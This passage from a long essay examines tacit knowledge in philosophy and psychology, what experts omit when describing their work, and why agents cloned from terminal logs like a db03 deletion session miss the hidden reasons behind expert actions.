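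The dispute is heated, but it has limited importance for somebody trying to complete a log. Both sides accept that a person can hear a true sentence about how to do something, believe it, and still be unable to do it. Stanley and Williamson would say that she knows the fact in the wrong way, and Ryle would say that she lacks the skill. Neither account gives a reason to expect that a comment beside each command would be enough to teach a reader the administrator's judgment.

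### Polanyi on clues and wholes

Ryle had explained why skill need not involve reciting rules. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, tried to explain why people often could not recite the rules even if they wanted to. He opened his book *The Tacit Dimension* with the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He conceded at once that it is hard to say exactly what this means, as the online essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) points out.

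*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) starts from perception. A person who recognises a friend in a crowd attends to the face and relies on its features without attending to them one by one. Polanyi calls her awareness of the face focal and her awareness of the features subsidiary. In his phrase, she attends *from* the features *to* the face. People can usually say what they are attending to, but they often cannot say what they are relying on, because they never attended to it. A person using a stick to feel her way in the dark soon stops noticing the jerks against her palm and feels the ground at the far end instead.

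A pianist who starts concentrating on her fingers may become unable to play, because the movements have lost their connection with the music. If the same holds for administrators, asking one to report the cues she is using could disrupt the work she is being asked about.

Polanyi cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary as a laboratory case of tacit knowledge. They showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not pick the syllables out when asked. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the result but, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. Polanyi treated it as confirming a structure he had already established from richer evidence, and it would be a weak basis for a theory of expertise.

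The bicycle is his best-known example. A cyclist who starts to tip stays up by steering into a curve on the side towards which she is falling. For an angle of imbalance α and a speed *v*, the radius *r* of the curve should satisfy

*r* ∝ *v*² / α

Few cyclists know the formula for keeping their balance, and those who do cannot balance by bearing it in mind. Polanyi concludes that the rider cannot state what she does, and that a correct statement would not help her to do it. These two conclusions are easy to confuse. The example cannot show that nobody could describe the skill, because the formula describes part of it.

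Polanyi is less careful elsewhere. Medical students spend weeks learning to see shapes in X-rays of the lung, and he says no one can put this kind of trained recognition into words. He answers the objection that teachers evidently do convey it by saying that the pupil has to discover the essential part for himself, and then cannot put it into words either. That may be true, but a teacher's failure to find the words is weak evidence that none exist.

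### Experts who no longer apply rules

Polanyi's examples are mostly of recognition and bodily skill. The operations researcher Stuart Dreyfus and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, extended the idea to decisions. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), written for the US Air Force, describes how people learn to fly, play chess and speak a foreign language.

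Their novice pilot reads instruments, which takes no flying experience, and follows rules about the readings. With experience she becomes competent and perceives patterns that no list of readings had taught her to see, such as being too high on the approach to landing. A proficient pilot also sees which patterns matter for her goal, but she still uses a maxim to decide what to do. An expert has met so many situations that each one automatically brings the appropriate response to mind. The brothers place mastery beyond expertise, but define it as spells of complete absorption, not a further mental capacity. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) restates the model with one more stage and keeps the claim that when things go normally "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions".

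If this is right, an administrator may have no reason for some of her commands except that the situation called for them. If an interviewer insisted on a rule, she would give one, but it might be a rule she used as a novice.

The evidence for the model is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Dreyfus brothers relied on pilot interviews, instruction manuals and earlier descriptions of chess players and of a man learning jazz piano. They also cite an experiment in which 24 people decided which items to turn over to test a rule. Twenty-two succeeded when the items were envelopes and stamps, and seven when they were arbitrary symbols. This shows that familiar material helps people reason, but they could still be following rules without noticing. A pilot's report that she was not using a rule doesn't exclude this either, since she would not notice an unconscious rule. The Dreyfuses admit that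 "there is no in-principle argument" against abstract rules stored in the brain, but they say there was no experimental evidence at all for them.

The model also fits poorly with how the administrators in the IBM studies handled dangerous work. Christine was experienced but still rehearsed from written instructions. The model's restriction to things going normally is important here, because a fluent expert may run her daily commands without deliberating but use a checklist when she is about to move an important customer's tables.

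### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how people pass knowledge to one another. His case was the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. Success was easy to see, because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to build one by the summer of 1971. He interviewed their members at length and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Several groups had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none that he spoke to had succeeded. The British laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff, and often failed even after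 a visit and had to go back. According to *Collins*, an online summary of his work, his later book *Changing Order* reports that a middleman was no use as an informant either.

The details of the case suggest a more ordinary explanation than the one Collins leaned toward in 1974, that the missing knowledge could not be put into words. He wrote then that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate in principle.

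Scientists also withheld some knowledge deliberately. They told him that early articles were meant to claim priority and left out enough to stop others from catching up. During visits, some hosts answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

In other cases nobody had noticed that a detail mattered. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode but does not show how long the lead should be. The capacitor is big and heavy, so people working from the diagram put it on the bench. The lead was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser did not work. People who had visited a working laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

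Written information could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that took this seriously could not make the electrodes. Another British group filed theirs roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail; both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

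The inductance problem could always have been put into words. It can be explained in two sentences, and readers of a physics magazine now know about it without having visited anyone. Collins himself came to this view. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, he says that his earlier writings had confused three kinds of tacit knowledge, and that much of what the laser builders lacked was of the shallowest kind.

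Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, names the three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. They leave it unsaid because they are keeping a secret, or because it does not occur to them that the other person needs it.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do without her being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
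- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. The rules of a language are his standard example.

He argues that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee", because nobody has a scientific account of how people absorb the ways of a group. The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to a learner, who cannot do the task until she has spent time with someone who can.

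### The example session, item by item

The word "tacit" tends to blur three kinds of knowledge that can be missing from a command log, such as the three lines typed on db03. Some of it is merely unrecorded there, because someone put it into words elsewhere. Some is unspoken, meaning that the administrator could have put it into words but nobody did. Some may be unsayable, meaning that she could not put it into words even if a colleague asked her directly.

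The colleague's reply is written down in the team's chat, so it is not tacit knowledge. Calling it tacit mistakes a filing problem for a philosophical one. The remedy is to keep the chat archive and link it to the session, which requires neither an interview nor a theory of expertise.

She would have mentioned the server's replacement at once if asked, which makes it relational knowledge in Collins's sense. She did not write it down because everyone on her team knew it, just as the laser builders did not mention where they had put the capacitor. Asking her would bring it out, but the person asking has to know there is something to ask about. An outsider reading `rm -rf main.old` might ask about backups and never think to ask whether the machine was still in service.

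The fact about the restored backup is just as easy to state, but she may never have thought of it while typing. As in Ginet's example of the door, the fact could have guided her without her putting it into words in her mind. If she mentions it a week later, she may be reporting a reason she acted on, or one she has since realized would have been a good one.

**The second look at the prompt.** The administrator could describe this glance if she remembered it, but if it has become a habit, she may not know that she does it. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls this unrecognised knowledge. A person does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks it up without either of them noticing. It can become explicit later, when somebody works out why it matters. An observer beside her has an advantage over an interviewer here,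 because he can see her look back at the host name and ask why.

On the day of the example, the dashboard looked normal. Suppose that on another day every number was within its limits, but the picture still bothered the administrator and she left the old copy alone. Asked why, she says that it did not look right. Polanyi would say that she relied on many small features to judge the state of the system, and cannot list them because she never focused on them. This is the part of the session most likely to involve knowledge that cannot be put into words. Even so, a colleague might help her discover that the replication graph, usually jagged, had become suspiciously smooth. Her reason would then be one she could state but had not recognised. If they find no such reason, others can still learn the skill the way medical students learn to read X-rays, by judging many cases and hearing each time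 whether an expert agrees.

**Knowing whose permission counts.** One colleague's "no" was enough for her. Perhaps he had run the last migration, and the manager whose name was on the server always deferred to him. The same answer from a newcomer would have meant only that he had not heard of anybody. A list of who owns which system records part of this knowledge, but a reader cannot learn from it when a casual answer is good enough or when a polite one hides a doubt. These expectations also change as people join and leave. Collins would count this as collective knowledge, which people acquire by being part of the organisation.

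Collins's 2001 study describes how such trust formed in one case. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for a very long time when struck, with a quality factor of up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. Members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week with them. Neither visit produced a high measurement, but the Glasgow physicists became convinced that the Russian figures were right. Their leader told Collins that after working with someone for a week "you either trust them or you don't". When pressed, he could put part of the reason into words: when the visitor predicted that a change would make the apparatus worse, it got worse. The group reproduced the high measurement the next summer.

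This list includes little bodily skill. An administrator may be able to type a key combination that she could not recite, but typing is a small part of the job, and it is the part that a keystroke log records.

### Whether anything learnable is beyond description

A sceptic can argue that all knowledge can in principle be put into words. Suppose a newcomer studies two hundred dashboards with an expert's verdict on each, and afterwards judges new ones correctly. The examples must have changed something definite in her. A complete description of that change would describe what she learned, so someone could in principle describe anything that people can learn from examples. The 2001 sapphire paper attributes a version of this view to "reductionists", who expect the physics and chemistry of the brain to account for every ability eventually. The view is compatible with the Dreyfuses' admission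 about abstract rules and with Ryle's remark that the reasons for success can always be stated in principle.

The objection refutes the claim that no description could exist, but it does much less to help a person who needs one. The expert may be unable to give it, and even a complete description of her brain would be useless to a trainee. Polanyi's formula is short and correct, but the cyclist cannot use it, while a machine that measured the angle and speed and controlled the steering might use it very well. Collins uses the example of cycling on the Moon to make a related point, that what people can do by following instructions depends partly on the accidents of the human body. Whether knowledge can be put into words therefore depends on who is speaking and who has to act on the words. Later attempts to describe expert behaviour with fitted models make use of this, because a model can capture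 regularities that the expert cannot state.

The objection is weaker against collective knowledge. Collins observed in 1974 that one could list every past use of the letter *x* in algebra and still have no guide to its next use. Similarly, someone with a list of every occasion on which a colleague's word was enough would have no guide to the next case. The sceptic can answer that members of the organisation do manage the next case, so something in them must determine how, and that something can be described. He may be right, but his description would go out of date as the organisation changed.

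The objection concerns what people can learn from examples, so it also does not cover the items that caused most of the trouble on db03. The colleague could give his answer in one word, but a thousand command histories from similar machines would not contain it. Her eye for a bad graph could be easier to pass on, even though she might never manage to explain it, if somebody kept the graphs.

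## What experts leave out when they explain or narrate their work

Experts who explain a task leave out many of its steps, and people also give reasons that played no part in what they did. Psychologists and training researchers found this in studies of other jobs, but it suggests that asking the administrator in the db03 session about her work, either during it or afterwards, may not fill every gap in the log. She could supply most of the missing information in a few sentences, by saying that the server was retired, that replication looked normal and that a colleague had no objection.

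### Why practised steps drop out of speech

A new administrator who logs in to db03 has to remind herself to read the host name in the prompt and compare it with the name in her instructions. After a few thousand logins she no longer has to remind herself, and she notices the host name only when it is wrong.

In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), the standard work on verbal reports, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon explained why such a step is hard to describe. People can report what they are attending to, or what they attended to a moment ago and still remember. Learners attend to each intermediate result because they need it to choose the next step. With practice, one step comes to trigger the next directly, so they no longer attend to the intermediate results and cannot report them. Unlike Polanyi's account of clues that nobody ever attends to, this one implies that the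 administrator could have described the step in her first month.

Experts are most likely to leave out frequent, uneventful steps, such as a check that nearly always passes. Analysts of aviation jobs treat such steps as a special problem. Seamster, Redding and Kaempf (1997), in *Determining automated skills*, devote a chapter to them because the traditional method of dividing a job into tasks and activities reveals little about the thinking inside each one. The most skilled operator may be a poor choice to narrate terminal work, since a colleague with a year's experience makes worse decisions but may still be aware of making them.

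### Reasons that people supply afterwards

A gap in a report does harm mainly when the speaker doesn't notice it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often fill the gap with a plausible reason and believe it. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

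Nisbett and Wilson also described an older experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. He wanted them to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, he walked past and set a cord moving, apparently by accident, and many then solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped them, even when he pressed them.

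In some of the experiments, people who had only heard the procedure described guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour largely by applying common theories about what causes such behaviour, and are right when the theory fits. If the administrator says she deleted the directory because replication was healthy, that may well be true, but any competent colleague would have suggested the same reason, so its plausibility is no evidence that it guided her.

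The argument has limits. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, but the administrator had several good reasons to go ahead and had attended to some of them. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a great deal about what they noticed, intended and did. The administrator is in a good position to remember that she looked at the dashboard before she logged in, but she is less able to know whether that was why she went ahead. Someone who wants to complete the log should ask her what she looked at and when, and treat her explanation of why she went ahead as a hypothesis.

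### Speaking during the task

Ericsson and Simon objected that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson relied on had asked participants to name causes they could not have known. The participants had to say what caused a choice, often after a delay, and often when the cause had never entered their attention. Ericsson and Simon thought it better to have people say their thoughts aloud as they occurred, without explaining them. On this view, the speaker only voices words already in her mind or finds words for an image she is already attending to. She may work more slowly but should think the same thoughts in the same order. If she is asked for explanations, however, she has to retrieve or invent material that the task did not require.

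In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this prediction in a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that had compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (the average correlation was −0.03), but performance improved when researchers asked people to describe or explain what they were doing. Both kinds of speaking tended to make the work take longer.

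On db03, an administrator who was thinking aloud might mutter "postgres… main dot old… db03, yes" and press Enter. An audio recording would then capture her second look at the prompt, which a terminal recorder cannot. It would probably not capture that the server was replaced in the spring, because nothing brought that to her mind. If the researcher asked her to explain each command, she might mention the replacement, the dashboard and the previous night's restore. But she might think of the restore only because she had to justify herself, and she might then stop to confirm it. The explained session would be safer and more informative than the silent one, but it would be a poor record of how she works when nobody asks her to explain.

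The meta-analysis compares how well people performed, so it does not show that a spoken commentary is complete. A person can perform just as well while mentioning only a tenth of what she noticed.

In 1979, Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial plant operators, raised a more basic difficulty. Nobody can observe thinking directly, so nobody can compare a verbal report with the thinking it describes. She suggested that a separate process may compose the report for the listener, and that the report may distort the thinking it describes. She still considered verbal reports useful for practical purposes where the distortion was small, and she reviewed the biases of different collection methods.

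Her objection is weaker for checks than for reasons. If the administrator says that she looked at the dashboard at ten past nine, a researcher can confirm or disprove this from the dashboard's access log, but no log can confirm that she based her decision on what she saw there.

### What surgeons left out

The best-known measurements of what experts omit come from surgery. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), Sullivan and colleagues filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They transcribed what the experts said and compared it with a list of 46 steps they had built using detailed interviews with three other surgeons.

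The experts left out 51% of the action steps on average, or about 14 of 27, and 73% of the five decision steps. They also omitted 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge. They often named an action without describing how to perform it, and explained how for only 13% of the actions.

The 73% omission rate for decisions is imprecise because it is based on only 15 chances to mention a decision, five for each of three experts. The experts omitted 11. If one surgeon had mentioned one more decision, the rate would have fallen by almost seven points.

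In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged section of the femoral artery. Four described the procedure from memory, and five had visual aids and surgical instruments to hand. The researchers picked the tenth at random for a structured interview, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting protocol. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Those with the instruments in front of them gave more complete descriptions, which suggests that surgeons could recall some of the missing steps with just a reminder.

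Clark and colleagues also report that the structured interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the unaided descriptions. This figure is easy to confuse with the study's 70% omission rate, and it is based on one interview with one surgeon.

Results like these have led to a general rule that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Yates, Feldon and Clark state it without qualification in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, which describes a training course. The surgical evidence for the rule comes from two studies, one of four surgeons and the other of three, and the research teams overlapped.

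In an older study closer to system administration, Chao and Salvendy (1994) examined how much procedural knowledge they could obtain from expert programmers. One expert's account supplied on average 41% of the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, 53% for debugging and 29% for an interpretation task. The last figure implies an omission rate of 71% and may be another source of the rule. When they pooled accounts from six experts, the shares rose to 87%, 88% and 62%. Even together, these six programmers and the seven surgeons are only 13 people, which is little evidence for a claim about experts in general. The programmers' figures also concern procedural knowledge, of which decisions are only a part.

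Sullivan's team scored the experts against a list that came from interviews, so a step counts as omitted even if the surgeon being scored does not perform it or thinks it unnecessary. An omission also does not show that the expert was unable to describe the step. He may have assumed that his trainees knew it, as Collins's laser builders did with their visitors. The prompted interviews give some idea of how many omitted steps the experts could describe. In those interviews, the same three experts gave 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 after questioning, which still left out a third of the list.

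For terminal work, the separate omission rates for actions and decisions matter more than any overall figure. An action that a surgeon forgets to mention is missing from a spoken lesson, but a command that an administrator forgets to mention is still in the log, with every option she typed. Her narration and log can therefore fill each other's gaps about actions, but both are weak on decisions. If she leaves out decisions as the surgeons did, adding a commentary to the log will supply fewer of the missing reasons than the commentary's length suggests.

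Pooling several experts' accounts, which worked well for the programmers, helps recover knowledge that the whole trade shares. Six administrators from other companies could list what to check before deleting a database directory, but none of them could say that db03 had been retired.

### An interview about three lines

Cognitive task analysis methods use structured interviews and observation to draw out the decisions and cues behind skilled work. The Critical Decision Method is one of the most widely used. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes how the interviewer asks an expert to recall a challenging incident, then spends up to two hours going through what she noticed, how she interpreted it and what she did. Focusing on one real event keeps her from reciting general rules.

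The deletion on db03 was not challenging, but an interview about it might begin with the interviewer showing the administrator the session recording and asking her to tell the story from the beginning. She might say, "I was clearing an old copy off a retired server. I asked whether anyone needed it, and then I deleted it." This account takes ten seconds. It is true and would sound complete if the interviewer stopped there, but it includes only one of her checks and one piece of context.

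He asks instead when the job began, and they draw a timeline. It starts before the login, so she has to account for the 15 minutes when she looked at the dashboard and wrote to her colleague. Then he goes through the timeline again with more pointed questions, called probes.

| Probe | What it could bring out | What could test the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What were you doing just before you pressed Enter? | The second look at the host name | Little; a pause in the recording fits many answers |
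| What on the dashboard told you that things were normal? | The replication graph, and perhaps the shape she expects it to have | The saved graph for that hour |
| Why was his answer enough? | He ran the last migration | The record of that migration |
| What else did you think of doing? | An abstention, such as renaming the directory and waiting a week | A message from that day, if she mentioned the idea |
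| What would have made you stop? | A different host name, or a replication failure | A simulation in which one of these occurs |
| Where would a newcomer go wrong? | Not knowing that the server had been replaced | Watching a newcomer attempt the job |

The wording of the first probe matters. If the interviewer points at the 4.21-second pause and asks whether she was checking the host name, she will probably agree, and neither of them will know whether she remembers doing it. She can answer the question about what would have made her stop from her general knowledge of databases, even if she hadn't looked at anything. That answer belongs in a training manual, but an editor who recorded it as something she did that morning would be inventing a check.

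A simulation could separate the two. Militello's team developed an interview in which the expert first works through a prepared scenario and then answers questions about each judgment she made. For db03, the scenario could use a copy of the server and a dashboard showing that replication had stopped. If the administrator deletes the directory anyway, she either did not look or did not understand what she saw. If she stops, her behaviour gives some support to her claim about what she would do, though she may look harder than usual because she knows she is being studied.

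Recordings of real events can also support an interview. *Stress and Decision-Making*, a report on research at a trauma centre, describes a video archive of more than 100 real cases, with recorded reviews by staff who took part and by experts who did not. In line with Nisbett and Wilson's point about observers, if an outsider gives the same explanation from the video alone, the participant's explanation adds little evidence about what she was thinking. A detail that only the participant supplies, and that the medical record confirms, is stronger evidence.

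The evidence that these interviews work is decent but incomplete. Militello cites research in which people described an incident the same way three and five months after the first interview. This shows that their accounts were stable, but a mistaken account could be stable too. She also cites studies of nurses in which interviews uncovered aspects of expertise missing from existing training materials, and an independent group of nurses judged the findings accurate. In a test of simplified methods she had helped design, 23 graduate students new to the technique interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians after a six-hour workshop. Raters found the material they collected relevant and accurate, but did not measure how much the students had missed.

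Trainees tend to learn more from training built on such interviews than from experts' unaided explanations. But Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier comparisons did not separate the source of the content from the design of the teaching, so trainees may have learned more because the lessons were better organised.

The method is also slow, taking two hours to cover three commands. At two hours per recording, interviews about the 80,870 public terminal recordings that Chu and colleagues collected for TerminalWorld would take more than 160,000 hours, or about 90 working years for the interviewer and the same total for the people interviewed. Most of those people would have forgotten the session. An organisation could interview people about a few dozen well-chosen incidents while memories were fresh, but it would have to choose the incidents partly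 on the basis of logs that do not show where the interesting decisions were.

### Checks that others can hear

An organisation that wants a record of checks can instead ask people to say each check aloud as they make it. Pairs of administrators already do this informally, as Christine and her colleague did. Japanese railways have a formal version for people working alone, called pointing and calling. A driver approaching a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows. Station staff and factory workers do the same with doors, gauges and valves.

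Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested pointing and calling in 1994 with a simple laboratory task in which participants pressed the correct button. Without pointing or calling, they pressed the wrong one 2.38% of the time. Calling alone reduced the error rate to 1.00%, pointing alone to 0.75%, and the two together to 0.38%, about a sixth of the original rate.

The result is strong for the kind of error the test measured. Participants could see the correct answer, and their mistakes were slips of attention or hand. An administrator who types a command into the wrong window makes a similar slip, and pointing at the prompt while saying "db03" should help her catch it. The routine offers much less protection against a false belief. Christine could have read every word of her first script aloud without finding out that the database was down. When she scheduled the wrong backup, calling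 out "sixteen hundred" would have been correct, and the mistake would have remained unless the routine also required her to name the job.

A recording of an administrator saying a server's name aloud is better evidence of a check than silence, but it shows only that she spoke. Someone who says "db03" forty times a day can say it without looking, and the routine may become as automatic as the glance it was meant to replace.

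Software can enforce a stricter check. When someone tries to shut down or restart a machine over a remote connection, Debian's `molly-guard` package asks her to type the machine's host name. If she thinks she is on db03 but is actually on its replacement, she types "db03" and the shutdown does not go ahead. The program compares the name she typed with the machine's real name, so it works even if she never looks at the prompt, and a session recording captures her answer. A similar guard could protect `rm` in a database directory. It would lose most of its value if she copied the name from the prompt, as Christine might well do.

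All of these measures change the work they record. Speaking takes time, and explaining tends to improve performance. People may also take more care when they are being recorded, or avoid saying that they are guessing. The sessions with the best commentary are therefore the least representative of ordinary work, and an agent trained on them would learn from people on their best behaviour. This bias is tolerable if the aim is a careful agent, but serious if somebody uses the same recordings to estimate how often administrators check.

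### Agents that put questions to an expert

An agent that can reach a human expert does not need to have every reason in its training data. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, built such an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. The agent plans and acts alone until it has failed at a step more than three times in a row. A second language model then asks a human player a question, follows up if it needs to, and writes a corrected plan. The researchers had used general question-answering problems to train this model to seek out information, so it learned how to ask without learning anything about the game.

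Ten experienced players served as experts for 15 tasks. On the hard tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, the agent succeeded 10% of the time on its own. When it showed the expert a log of its actions and took whatever advice the expert gave, it succeeded 68% of the time. With the questioning model between the agent and the expert, the best version succeeded 82% of the time. The average time an expert spent on a hard task also fell, from 310 seconds to 79.

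The difference between those last two arrangements is informative because both used the same kind of expert. An expert who receives a log has to work out what went wrong and then decide what to tell the agent. A question shows her what information is missing, much as a probe does in an interview. It also concerns a problem in front of her, so she does not have to reconstruct why she did something last week. Nisbett and Wilson's findings therefore cast less doubt on her answer, but she may still leave out whatever seems too obvious to say.

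Wang and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as tacit and nearly impossible to write down in full. Their two main examples are that mining stone requires a pickaxe and that stone is found by digging downwards. Each fits in a sentence, so they are more like the unspoken facts about db03 than the ability to spot a bad graph. The experiment shows that an agent can collect such knowledge with little effort when it needs it, but provides little evidence about judgment that an expert cannot explain.

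The rule for when to ask would also need to change before such an agent could look after servers. Waiting for repeated failures makes sense in a game, where a failed search for stone wastes only a few minutes. In tests on the stone pickaxe, letting the agent ask after fewer failures used more of the expert's time, while making it wait for more than three sharply reduced its success. But deleting the wrong directory does not register as a failure, because the command succeeds. An agent on db03 would have to ask whether anybody still needed the old copy before first trying to delete it. It could not learn to do so from the administrator's log, because she asked her colleague that question in the chat.

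## Learning to act from records that lack the reasons

An agent trained on the administrator's log will learn something from it, even if it does not learn to ask her colleague.

Let *a* be the expert's action and *h* the visible history, everything the record shows before that action. Let *u* be the hidden variable, a fact the expert acted on but the record omits. In the db03 session, *h* is the login and the change of directory, *a* is the `rm` line, and *u* is whether anybody still needed the old copy.

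1. The expert's action depends on *u* as well as on *h*.
2. The record contains *h* and *a* but not *u*.
3. Behaviour cloning learns *p*(*a* | *h*), the probability of each action given the visible history.
4. That probability is an average over the values that *u* may have had:

   *p*(*a* | *h*) = Σᵤ *p*(*u* | *h*) · *p*(*a* | *h*, *u*)

5. The clone therefore takes each action at the expert's average rate for that history, whatever *u* is.

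In the formula, *p*(*u* | *h*) is how often each value of *u* occurs with the history *h*, and *p*(*a* | *h*, *u*) is how often the expert takes action *a* when she knows both. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same problem and illustrates it with drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that nobody can see on the road. A car that learns from their driving but does not get the forecast will slow down some of the time on icy and dry roads alike.

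Step 3 describes an ideal clone, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. Real clones only approximate this. More data of the same kind cannot solve the problem, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

### A thousand deletions

Suppose the records cover 1,000 occasions that look alike. Each time, the administrator logs in to a retired database server and enters the directory that holds an old copy of the data. On 50 of these occasions, somebody still needs the copy. She knows which ones, so she logs out without deleting it. She deletes the copy on the other 950 occasions, and none of these deletions does any harm.

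The clone deletes with probability 0.95 every time. Over another thousand such occasions, it will on average delete 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 copies that somebody needs and keep 47.5 that nobody needs. Its expected number of deletions is 950, the same as the expert's, so anyone who compared only their deletion rates would find no difference.

The abstentions may never enter the data. An administrator who already knows that a copy has to stay has little reason to log in, so no session is recorded. Every record then ends in a deletion, the clone always deletes, and the number of harmful deletions rises to 50. An agent that always takes the most probable action, instead of sampling from the probabilities, also makes 50 harmful deletions, even if the data include the abstentions.

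Deleting 95% of the time is a poor compromise. Suppose that safely freeing the disk space gains 1 unit and destroying a copy somebody needs loses 100. Over 1,000 cases, the expert gains 950 units. The clone gains 902.5 but loses 4,750, so it would have done better never to delete. For an agent that cannot see *u*, gains and losses both grow in proportion to how often it deletes. Its best policy is therefore to always delete if a harmful deletion loses less than 19 units, and never delete if it loses more. The records do not include these values, so the clone cannot learn from them which policy is better.

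Visible checks help, but less than one might hope. Suppose the expert knows the answer from memory half the time and otherwise runs a reliable command that prints whether anybody still needs the copy, and that the share of needed copies is the same in both halves. The clone will then run the check half the time and act correctly on the result. But it will delete without checking 47.5% of the time, which destroys 50 × 0.475 = 23.75 needed copies. Filtering the visible checks out of the training data raises the number of needed copies destroyed back to 47.5.

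The table shows how the result changes with the expert's reliance on memory. The last column is for an agent that always takes the most probable action.

| Occasions on which the expert relies on memory | Clone deletes without checking | Harmful deletions per 1,000 | Harmful deletions, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 23.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 57% | 28.5 | 50 |
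| All | 95% | 47.5 | 50 |

The jump in the last column comes at about 51%, where deleting at once overtakes checking as the expert's most common first move. The agent always checks below that point and never checks above it. In both columns, the better the expert's memory, the worse the records are for teaching the agent. A newcomer who has to look everything up would leave records that are safer to learn from than a veteran's, if the newcomer's checks were as reliable.

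### When the average is good enough

Some hidden variables do not make a clone perform worse. If the administrator tends to delete old copies when she has a few minutes before lunch, her free time affects whether she deletes them but not whether the deletion does harm. A clone that deleted at her average rate would therefore do as well as she does.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) works out exactly when this holds for a single action. The paper describes a situation with a causal diagram, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and assumes that nobody recorded how well the action turned out. It calls the expert's performance imitable if the data determine a policy that would match that performance in every case that fits the diagram.

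Their first theorem covers an expert and a learner with the same information. Copying works if the learner sees every direct cause of the expert's action. Their second theorem covers a learner that sees less. Imitation is then possible if and only if some set of variables visible to the learner blocks every path that could relate the action to the outcome other than through the action's own effects. On db03, the need for the old copy affects both whether the administrator deletes it and whether deleting it does harm. Neither the login nor the change of directory blocks that path, so the learner cannot imitate her performance.

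The paper's example is a driver filmed by a drone. The driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the drone records only speeds and positions. In a simplified version where every quantity has two possible values, the driver always makes the right move and scores 1. The recorded positions don't indicate the right move, so an exact clone does no better than a coin toss and scores 0.5.

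"Not imitable" means that no policy works in every case that fits the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that imitation is sometimes still possible given the actual numbers in the data. Their method needs a recorded quantity through which the action has its whole effect on the outcome. The db03 record has no such quantity, because the terminal looks the same after every successful deletion.

An expert may also ignore the hidden variable in some situations. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a driver whose speed depends on a speed limit that the data omit. A clone would drive at her average speed, which could be too fast on a winding road and too slow on a motorway. In heavy traffic, however, the limit does not affect her speed, so the clone can copy her.

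Administrators do many things this way. For example, someone who clears a cache that the software rebuilds by itself does not need to know who uses it. The argument therefore applies only to the parts of a log where the expert acted on something that the log lacks and that affected the outcome. Identifying those parts takes knowledge from outside the log. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that, even with a full causal diagram, deciding whether imitation is possible becomes NP-hard once such exceptions are included, so no known method is fast in every case.

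### When the agent sees what the record omits

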